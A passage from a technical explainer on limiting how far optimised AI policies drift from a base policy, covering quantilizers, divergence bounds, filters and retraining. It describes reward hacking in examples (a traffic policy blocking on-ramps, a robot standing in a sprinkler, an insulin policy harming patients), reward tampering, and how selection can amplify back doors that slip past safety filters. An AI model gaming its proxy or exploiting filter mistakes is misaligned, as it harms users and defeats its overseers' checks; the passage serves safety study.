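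For a language model, the imitator's questions could be a serious nuisance. If disagreement leaves 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator asks ten times on average during a 1,000-token answer. Most of these questions would come in unfamiliar situations, where a developer might most want superhuman work. Pessimism also lowers the probability of useful outputs, so g falls and a given ratio cap allows less performance. In some situations no policy may be close to the imitator, so Cohen and colleagues let the optimiser refuse to act.

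The biggest obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a good approximation. An ensemble of models could approximate the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. If all the models make the same mistake, their predictions won't differ and the system won't request help.

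Developers can already run the consensus sampler of Kalai and colleagues, a related method that needs only samples and probabilities from several existing models. Like the pessimistic imitator, it limits each output's probability according to the models that assign it lower probabilities, but it abstains where the pessimistic imitator would query the demonstrator. In a small test, the sampler drew on two ordinary image sources and a third that hid credit card numbers in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, it never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one round and on none when allowed four.

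The test was easy because both ordinary sources drew on the same model and so agreed perfectly. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, or about 1% after 44 rounds. But the overlap between separately trained language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

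More recent work on asking for help no longer relies on exact imitation. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start from a problem with two unlabelled actions, one leading permanently to high reward and the other to low. No agent can learn which is which by trying them, so it needs a mentor. Their agent asks the mentor when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise applies what it learned in similar ones. They prove that the share of steps on which it asks and its average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor both fall towards zero.

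This holds even when mistakes are permanent and no situation repeats exactly, but it assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. If situations differ along n dimensions, the bound on the average shortfall after T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is extremely slow when n is large. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against its mentor, so the guarantee is of roughly human performance when the mentor is human.

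## How the bounds compound over long tasks

The bounds so far treat everything an agent does on a task as a single output. Developers often limit the divergence at each token or action instead, because a limit on one step is easier to enforce. But the bound on harm depends on the divergence over the whole task, and small divergences at each step can add up to a large total.

### KL adds and ratio caps multiply

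By the chain rule, the KL divergence for a whole task is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the histories that the optimised policy produces. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token over 1,000 tokens gives 100 nats. For a single token, 0.1 nats is a modest change, about enough to raise a word's probability from 0.50 to 0.72. But at that rate a policy reaches 20.7 nats after 208 tokens, which is enough to make a back door certain in the running example.

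Ratio caps multiply across steps, because the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose an agent picks at random from the best 1% of the base policy's actions at each of 100 steps. Each action can become 100 times as likely, so the whole sequence can become 10²⁰⁰ times as likely. With b at 10⁻⁹, the bound on the probability of a back door exceeds 1 by the fifth step. To stay within the developer's cap of 100,000, the agent could select this strictly at only two steps. If it spread the cap evenly over all 100 steps, it could discard only the worst 11% of actions at each step.

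How much of this increase applies to a harm depends on how many steps the harm takes. Suppose one action is enough to cause it, and the base policy always gives that action a small probability, whatever has happened before. Selecting from the best 1% then makes the total risk at most 100 times the sum of those small probabilities, however long the task. A harm that takes five particular actions can become 100⁵, or ten billion, times as likely.

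Selecting step by step also avoids the limit that the number of draws places on best-of-n. A developer who draws 100 candidate actions at each of 100 steps and keeps the best each time uses only 10,000 draws but can make some sequences almost 10²⁰⁰ times as likely.

### Ordinary actions and extraordinary plans

Suppose traders buy one share half the time and sell one share the other half. After 100 trades, they usually end up within about 20 shares of where they started. Suppose an agent imitates them, but its proxy reward rises with the number of shares it holds. If it chooses from the half of actions with the highest proxy reward at each trade, it will buy every time. No single purchase would surprise anyone, but the traders would buy 100 times in a row only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. An agent that never stops buying might corner the market, which these traders would never do.

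A quantilizer that ranks complete sequences of trades behaves very differently:

| Rule | Average shares gained in 100 trades | Ratio cap on the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the traders | 0 | 1 |
| Best half of sequences | 8 | 2 |
| Best 1% of sequences | 27 | 100 |
| Best 1 in 100,000 sequences | 44 | 100,000 |
| Best half of actions at each trade | 100 | 10³⁰ |

Taylor's cost bound keeps its factor of 1/q only if the quantilizer chooses among complete courses of action, so Carey defines the "actions" in multi-step tasks as whole policies.

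*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also applies quantilization to whole policies, in environments where the observed reward is wrong in some states. Suppose a policy earns an average observed reward of v from n states, each of which contributes at least v/n. If k of those states are corrupt and have no true reward, the policy's average true reward is still at least (1 − k/n) · v. With v = 0.8 and 10 corrupt states out of 100, this lower bound is 0.72. Under weak assumptions about the environment, suitable sets of states may exist only when v is close to zero, so the guaranteed reward would be close to zero too. The guarantee still rules out total failure, unlike the paper's corresponding result for ordinary reinforcement learning.

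The paper gives a more optimistic estimate for practice, that an agent could choose at random from a large range of winning policies by giving up about 20% of its observed reward. Policies that tamper with the reward signal may be comparatively rare, because overriding sensors may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. But selecting one action at a time could produce such a sequence if each action looked ordinary and scored well.

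### Why repeated games are hard for quantilizers

Selecting whole sequences is safer, but its benefit per decision shrinks as the task gets longer. A quantilizer that takes the best 1% of sequences always buys when there is only one trade. It buys 63% of the time with 100 trades and 51% with 10,000, which is barely different from imitation. This is one reason Taylor warned, as MIRI reported, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent faces the same kind of decision many times.

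The developer can get a tighter bound by assuming that the games are separate, meaning each game's hidden cost depends only on the action in that game. Quantilizing every game with q = 0.01 then multiplies the total expected cost by at most 100, even though the ratio for the whole sequence may be vastly larger. The assumption is plausible for 100 unrelated programs, but it fails if weaknesses in several programs are harmless individually but together let an attacker in.

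### Quantilal control

Quantilal control extends the idea to tasks where one action affects which choices come later. It applies to finite Markov decision processes, which have a finite number of states and actions, and where the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward and the hidden penalty both depend on the state. The penalty is the kind of cost used in Taylor's theorem, and it averages at most 1 under the base policy.

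Let Z_π(s) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less if the designer discounts the future. The quantilal policy maximises

average reward − η · (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_π₀(s) over all states s),

where η sets how much one unit of penalty matters. The largest ratio is also the worst average penalty that an adversary could arrange, for the same reason as with single outputs. The maximum is therefore a guarantee: whatever the true penalty is, the average reward minus η times the average penalty can't be lower.

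The earlier example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for x, y and z, extends to long tasks if x, y and z are places that an agent can move between freely. The base policy chooses a place independently at each step and spends 90%, 9% and 1% of its time in them. With η = 0.05, the quantilal policy spends 90% of its time in y and 10% in z. Its average reward is 1.1 and its largest ratio is 10, so it guarantees 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.06 for the base policy. If it also chooses independently at each step, every 100-step sequence it produces is 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. Yet its average penalty is at most 10 times the base policy's, because the penalty depends only on where the agent is, not on how it got there.

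When the agent can't move freely, the quantilal policy may no longer be equivalent to sampling from a top fraction. But it never needs to remember earlier states, and with a standard geometric discount it can choose actions using the current state alone. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose them at random.

A linear program can find the best guaranteed value in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description, using two unknowns for each state, its value to the agent and its penalty. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) improved on an earlier approximation result by showing that an algorithm can also find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time. Quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation for these processes.

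To use the method, the designer must know how the environment behaves and how much time the base policy spends in each state. The method also covers only penalties that depend on the state. If a harm depends on the order of events, the state has to record that order. With ten actions and 100 steps, recording every action creates 10¹⁰⁰ possible final states, and the limit on states becomes a limit on whole sequences again. A language model already has this problem because its state is all the text so far.

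### A working limit for whole texts

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) enforces a limit on divergence over the whole text, one token at a time, to stop a language model from copying copyrighted books. It combines a capable "risky" model, which may have memorised such books, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, it uses the distribution closest to the risky model's among those within a set KL divergence of the safe model's.

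The allowance for the next token, when t tokens have already been written, is

k_t = max(0, (t + 1) · k − KL used so far − debt),

where k is the basic allowance per token. Tokens on which the models agree use little, which leaves more for later ones. The debt depends on the prompt. It is the average of the five largest log-ratios by which the risky model finds a prompt token more likely than the safe model does, counting only positive ones. A famous opening line therefore produces a large debt, which is useful because copying usually starts early in the output.

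For example, suppose k is 0.5 nats and the debt is 3 nats. The first six tokens come from the safe model alone. The seventh has an allowance of 0.5 nats, and if it uses only 0.1, the eighth has 0.9. This rule releases the budget gradually, whereas the agent that Cohen and colleagues trained could use most of its budget in the first few turns.

By the chain rule, the KL divergence from the safe model over a text of up to T tokens is at most k · T minus the debt, or zero if the debt exceeds k · T. In the example, this bound is 97 nats when T = 200.

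This gives more protection when the safe model is less likely to write the passage. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 5%. Writing the whole passage every time would then take 599 nats. Without a debt, k = 0.5 nats per token allows verbatim copying up to 17% of the time. At 3 nats or more per token, there is no guarantee against copying. He and colleagues tested values of k from 0.1 to 20.

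They also built a version that caps the ratio at each token. With the same k of 0.5, it limits the probability of copying that passage to about 10⁻²¹⁷. This version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version but a worse one for factual accuracy. They keep KL as the main version partly because copyright cases depend on substantial similarity, which makes a worst-case limit seem too restrictive.

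To measure copying, they prompted the models with excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the output with the originals. The table shows the best quality each method reached while closing at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the safe one, TinyComma 1.8B. TokenSwap is an earlier method that takes the probabilities of common words from the smaller model.

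| Method | Supported claims in biographies | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.02 |

He and colleagues describe the fluency and accuracy as close to the risky model's. Generation was about 1.1 times slower. Accuracy can still suffer when only the risky model has learned a rare fact, because the algorithm can't distinguish such facts from memorised text. Giving every token the same fixed allowance, or making the whole budget available at the start, produced a worse trade-off.

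The approach suits preventing copying because a long passage is very improbable under a model that has never seen it. A back door that the base model writes with probability b = 10⁻⁹ is far more likely than such a passage. Even the smallest setting tested allows 20 nats of divergence over 200 tokens, which permits back doors in up to 97% of programs under the KL version and 49% under the ratio version.

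### Total risk and total usefulness

An agent that works indefinitely needs a limit on its total risk. If the developer's risk limit of 10⁻⁴ has to cover N tasks together, the ratio cap for each task is 100,000/N. By the single-task exchange rate, if the base policy solves a problem once in ten million attempts, the policy can solve it with probability at most 0.01/N per task. The expected number of solutions is therefore at most 0.01, however many tasks there are. After 100,000 tasks, even the base policy uses up the whole risk limit.

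Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves a related result about an endless series of decisions. A system keeps proposing changes to itself, and a gate accepts or rejects each one, with no base policy involved. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability rₙ and a safe one with probability uₙ. Scrivens asks whether the sum of rₙ over all steps can stay finite while the sum of uₙ grows without limit.

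The gate sees certain features of each change. Let P₊ be the distribution of those features for safe changes and P₋ the distribution for unsafe ones. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives

uₙ ≤ M · rₙ^(1 − 1/α), for any α > 1,

where M is the average of (P₊/P₋)^α under P₋, raised to the power 1/α. The logarithm of M is a multiple of the Rényi divergence of order α, so M is finite whenever that divergence is. As α grows, the bound approaches the familiar ratio cap, with uₙ at most C times rₙ.

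Suppose rₙ is at most c/n^p for some p > 1, which keeps the total risk finite. If M is finite for some α above p/(p − 1), the bound on uₙ also has a finite total. For example, suppose the features are a single score that follows a bell curve for each kind of change, with the averages one standard deviation apart. If rₙ = 1/n², setting α = 3 shows that the total of uₙ is below 9.8. Even if there were infinitely many proposals and all of them were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average.

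The theorem doesn't cover every way of keeping total risk finite. If rₙ shrinks like 1/(n · ln² n), the total risk is finite but the total of uₙ can still be infinite. (This can't happen if P₊/P₋ never exceeds some cap C, because total usefulness is then at most C times total risk.) Scrivens answers with an exact limit for a finite number of steps. With the same bell curves and a total risk of 1, the totals are:

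| Steps | Most the gate can achieve | Accepting half of safe changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1 million | 87 | 500,000 |

The middle column grows very slowly but without limit. The slow growth is specific to bell curves, and other distributions could allow faster growth.

The theorem also assumes that the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap, so it fails if the gate can separate them perfectly. It may not apply when the possible changes form a discrete set. If the distributions shift over time, the proof requires the risk to shrink faster.

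Scrivens proposes avoiding the theorem with a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. If a system is safe by a margin m, and its behaviour changes by at most L for each unit of change in its parameters, then every change smaller than m/L is safe. This gate is still a classifier, since it accepts some changes and rejects others, although Scrivens presents verification as fundamentally different from classification. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it examines the parameters directly and finds a region with no unsafe changes, where the overlap assumption doesn't hold.

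Scrivens tested the rule on GPT-2, a small language model, counting a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed below twice its starting level. All 50 changes sampled inside the region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 sampled outside it. The guarantee depends on the estimate of L being high enough. Total usefulness here counts accepted changes, not how much they improve the system, so a gate could meet the condition by accepting tiny changes around the same starting point forever.

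## Getting more performance for the same risk limit

A developer who knows only the harm's base probability cannot improve the exchange rate of b/g between the harm B and the useful event G by changing the divergence measure. Learning more about the harm can improve it, as can starting from a base policy with a higher ratio of useful to harmful outputs.

### Assuming that the proxy tracks the true reward

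Taylor's cost bound allows for an enormous hidden cost on one very rare output. Laidlaw and colleagues make an assumption that limits such costs. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, for some r above zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. For any policy π that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits, they prove that

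true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · X)],

where X is the chi-squared divergence of π from the base policy. Each gain is the rise in average reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy.

To prove this, rescale both rewards so that under the base policy each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the rescaled proxy P and the rescaled true reward V. The difference P − rV also averages zero under the base policy, and its variance there is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Its average under π is

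Σ (P − rV) · (π − π₀) = Σ [√π₀ · (P − rV)] · [(π − π₀)/√π₀].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, which are 1 − r² and X. The proxy gain therefore exceeds r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²) · X), and rearranging this gives the theorem.

A ratio cap of C keeps X at or below C − 1, so the possible loss grows no faster than the square root of C, whereas under Taylor's assumption it can grow in proportion to C. If the proxy's variance is finite, the same argument limits the proxy gain to √X, so the gain can't grow without bound the way it can with a heavy-tailed proxy under a KL budget.

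The guarantee still runs out quickly. Suppose the proxy rewards are spread evenly under the base policy. Best-of-n then has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and the theorem guarantees these gains in true reward, in standard deviations:

| n | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −0.74 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| 100 | −8.8 | −1.5 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | −35 | −8.9 | −1.4 |

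A negative entry means the theorem can't rule out a fall in true reward. At n = 100,000, which the developer's risk limit allows in the running example, the correlation would have to exceed 0.99997 for the guarantee to be positive.

A developer who maximises the guarantee can never do worse than the base policy, because staying at the base policy guarantees a gain of zero. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r below 1, there are tasks where the guarantee can't rise above zero even though some policy improves both rewards.

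A member of the *Catastrophic Goodhart* team has praised the theorem for showing that chi-squared works where KL doesn't. They expect it to help mainly when the base policy is already capable, though, because the new policy can't make any state exponentially more likely. The table supports this for graded rewards. With a pass-or-fail test, the theorem can guarantee an improvement however rarely the base model passes, because sampling until a program passes gives the largest proxy gain possible for its chi-squared divergence. But r is hard to estimate when passes are rare, because the estimate depends on them. If the base model passes once in a million attempts, the developer needs to sample several million programs to see even a few passes.

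Rare harms cause a worse problem with estimating r. Suppose the test score measures a program's quality perfectly but misses back doors, each as bad as a million-standard-deviation fall in quality. If b is 10⁻⁹ and back doors are unrelated to the score, the true correlation is about 0.03. A sample of a million programs would almost certainly contain no back doors, so the developer would measure a correlation of 1. The assumption is therefore most useful for ordinary failures that show up in a sample.

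### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence between occupancy measures, which record how much of its time a policy spends in each state taking each action. Limiting the change in individual actions isn't enough. In a simulator of insulin treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on saving money. A policy that was only slightly more likely to give a little less insulin at each step pushed patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward for every task. (For a chatbot that answers once, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.)

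The experiments tested penalties in five settings, with five training runs each. In the traffic simulator, the policy rewarded only for average speed blocked highway on-ramps, which let cars already on the highway move freely. In a small grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared watered. For the language model, a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy.

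The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
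| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

These results are stronger evidence for measuring occupancy than for choosing chi-squared over KL. The chi-squared penalty's advantage on the language model is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on the states visited had a median of −10.24, better than any chi-squared penalty. One of the penalised policies also beat the value in the grid world's last column, so that column is not an upper bound.

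Each figure uses the best penalty weight for that method, which a developer couldn't choose this way without access to the true reward. The theorem suggests a weight of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, and chi-squared penalties did well over a wider range of weights than KL penalties. The experiments also don't certify a bound on harm, because the algorithm only estimates the divergence. It does this with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and that network sees few examples of the rarest states.

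### Filtering out harms that a checker can recognise

A developer who can recognise some back doors can reject them before choosing an output. If a filter catches 99% of back doors and passes almost every other program, back doors make up about 10⁻¹¹ of the programs that pass. When the ratio cap is measured from this filtered base policy, it can rise from 100,000 to ten million within the same risk limit of 10⁻⁴. The higher cap allows a policy that always solves a problem the base model solves once in ten million attempts.

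This works only if the filter rejects a larger share of harmful programs than of useful ones. Brilliant code may look strange, and a filter that also rejected 99% of the useful programs would not improve the tradeoff between performance and risk.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, separate two ways that filtering followed by selection goes wrong. Contamination is the harm that the filter lets through. Amplification is the further increase in harm when the developer selects the highest-scoring output among those that passed. The filtered base policy produces harmful outputs with probability κ. By a version of the earlier chi-squared bound, the optimised policy's probability of harm differs from κ by at most √(X · κ · (1 − κ)), where X is now the divergence from the filtered policy.

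With κ at 10⁻¹¹, an X of about 1,000 meets the developer's risk limit, compared with about 10 without a filter. But even with X at zero, the probability of harm is κ, so limiting divergence can't make up for a bad filter.

The filter's average accuracy is weak evidence that κ is small enough. Wachi and colleagues show that κ is at most the filter's mean squared error divided by the share of outputs that pass and by the square of the passing threshold. For a filter with an error of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.95 that passes half the outputs, this bound proves only that κ is at most 2.2%. With the same threshold and pass rate, proving that κ is at most 10⁻¹¹ this way would require an error of about 5 × 10⁻¹².

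How much best-of-n amplifies harm depends on which of the passing outputs score highest. Suppose 1% of the base policy's outputs are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every safe output that passes. Best-of-100 then returns a harmful output at least 63% of the time, and best-of-500 at least 99% of the time. If the harmful share of passing outputs approaches 1 as the score rises, the probability of harm approaches 1 as n grows, however small κ is. The earlier bound of n times the base probability still holds, but it exceeds 1 when n is large enough.

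In a toy simulation, 39% of outputs were safe and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The harmful outputs had a lower true reward than the safe ones, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large. When passing outputs were selected by reward model score, the share of selections that were harmful rose from about 2% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. Picking at random among the passing outputs kept the share near 2%, so selecting by score caused the increase.

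Wachi and colleagues then ran the same kind of pipeline on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 714 prompts designed to elicit harm and 256 answers to each. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the answers, and a separate classifier determined which of the remaining answers were harmful. With a reward model called Beaver, the harmful share of selected answers rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. With another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%, although the filtered answers were the same.

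The harmful selections fall into two kinds. With 256 draws, 1.6% of selections were harmful because no safe answer had passed. In another 11.7% of selections under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork, a harmful answer was selected over at least one safe one.

The result was therefore far from the theory's worst case. Selection multiplied the harm by about 1.5 with one reward model and reduced it with the other, while a cap of 256 would have allowed harm to become certain. Contamination was a larger problem than selection. However, the same experiment would not detect a back door with a base probability of 10⁻⁹.

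To limit amplification, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling. It clips the scores to a fixed range and multiplies each passing output's probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero where that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Each output is then at most 1 + range/β times as likely as under the filtered base policy, so a range of 4 and a β of 1 give a ratio cap of 5. In the toy simulation, where κ is 2.5%, this cap would keep the probability of harm at or below 12.5% for any number of draws. The method isn't always safer in practice. With Skywork and 256 draws, it selected harmful answers 8.7% of the time, more often than ordinary selection did, because it made less use of a reward model that happened to give safe answers higher scores.

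The analysis assumes that the developer draws the answers independently and filters them once. An agent that revises its work until the filter accepts it could find the filter's mistakes much faster.

### Limiting only the consequences that matter

Taylor's "targeted-impact" quantilizer is meant to have a low impact in one domain that the designer specifies, but not necessarily overall. According to MIRI, this might bring more of the benefits of maximisation without a proportional rise in harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether it improves anything, because the condition that Taylor derives for it looks the same as the one for an ordinary quantilizer and so seems to lead to the same algorithm. The post admits confusion on this point and asks for a correction.

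If the harm can depend on any feature of the output, the optimality theorem applies unchanged, and the designer can't get more performance for the same risk limit. A designer who can assume that the harm depends on only part of the output can do better, because the ratio cap then needs to hold only for that part.

For example, suppose a program can open the user's systems to outsiders only through the network addresses it contacts. The developer could generate one program from the base model, note its list of addresses, and then search without limit for the best program that contacts exactly those addresses. Each list is still as likely as it was under the base model, so the probability of a back door stays at 10⁻⁹, even if the search finds a program that the base model would write once in a trillion attempts. Quantilal control relies on a similar assumption, that the penalty can depend on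 the state but not on how the agent got there.

The guarantee holds only if the assumption is true. If a program can also let outsiders in through a flaw in how it checks passwords, the harm depends on more than the list of addresses, and an unlimited search could make such flaws certain. The developer has replaced a statistical claim about how often the base model does harm with a technical claim about how harm can happen. Security engineers may be able to defend that technical claim for a small program in a restricted environment, but doing so is much harder for an agent that talks to people.

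### Starting from a more capable base policy

The developer can also change the base policy, for instance by prompting the model to write as an extremely capable person. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that this raises the odds of bad outcomes even if the person is well-meaning. Its example is a biologist who invents a very beneficial technology that also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

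Suppose one in 1,000 of the base model's programs imitates an exceptional programmer, and the prompt selects exactly those. If only exceptional programmers solve a certain problem, the prompt raises g from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. The benefit depends on who writes the back doors:

| Who writes back doors | New b | Ratio cap for a risk limit of 10⁻⁴ | Highest π(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmers, equally often | 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 | 1 |
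| Only exceptional programmers | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.01 |

The highest π(G) without the prompt was also 0.01, so the prompt brings no improvement in the second case. A developer who kept using the old b would permit back doors in up to 10% of programs.

Retraining can shift the base policy further toward high-reward outputs. The commenter who suggested repeatedly training the model on its own outputs also pointed out that if the training data includes rewards, a developer can make a quantilizer by asking the model for outputs with rewards in the top 5% of those seen so far. Each round of retraining then raises the reward needed to reach the top 5%.

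In an idealised version, each new model perfectly copies the best fraction q of the previous model's outputs, and the ranking never changes. Caps multiply across rounds, so after k rounds the cap relative to the first base policy is q⁻ᵏ.

With q = 0.05, b = 10⁻⁹ and g = 10⁻⁷, the limits grow as follows:

| Rounds | Largest ratio to the first base policy | Highest back-door probability | Highest π(G) |
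|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 0.00016 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 0.0032 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 64 million | 0.064 | 1 |

The developer's risk limit no longer holds after four rounds, because the worst-case probability of a back door is then 160,000 times the original. Treating the new model as a base policy with b = 10⁻⁹ and applying another cap of 100,000 would therefore guarantee nothing.

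Retraining also removes a limit on selection from a fixed base model, which is the number of draws it takes. Collecting 10,000 programs from the top one in 3.2 million takes 32 billion draws. Five rounds of retraining that each keep 10,000 programs out of 200,000 can reach the same ratio with only a million draws. Because it takes so few draws, the developer can exceed the risk limit and may not notice.

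Filtering the kept programs before each retraining would help with recognisable harms. Suppose a filter removes all back doors except the 1% that are of a kind it always misses. These start with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and can still become 20 times as likely in each round, so the risk stays within the limit for five rounds instead of three.

The cap of q⁻ᵏ also doesn't cover new harms from imperfect copying. A pessimistic imitator could limit those in theory, but it would have to ask for help.

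The developer can fix this by estimating b again for each new base model before selecting from it. By the 3/n rule, a cap of C on top of the new model requires about 30,000 · C of its outputs, none of them harmful. Using the retrained model as it is (C = 1) requires 30,000 outputs. Another round of keeping the best 5% (C = 20) requires 600,000, and a new cap of 100,000 requires three billion, the same number as for the first base model.
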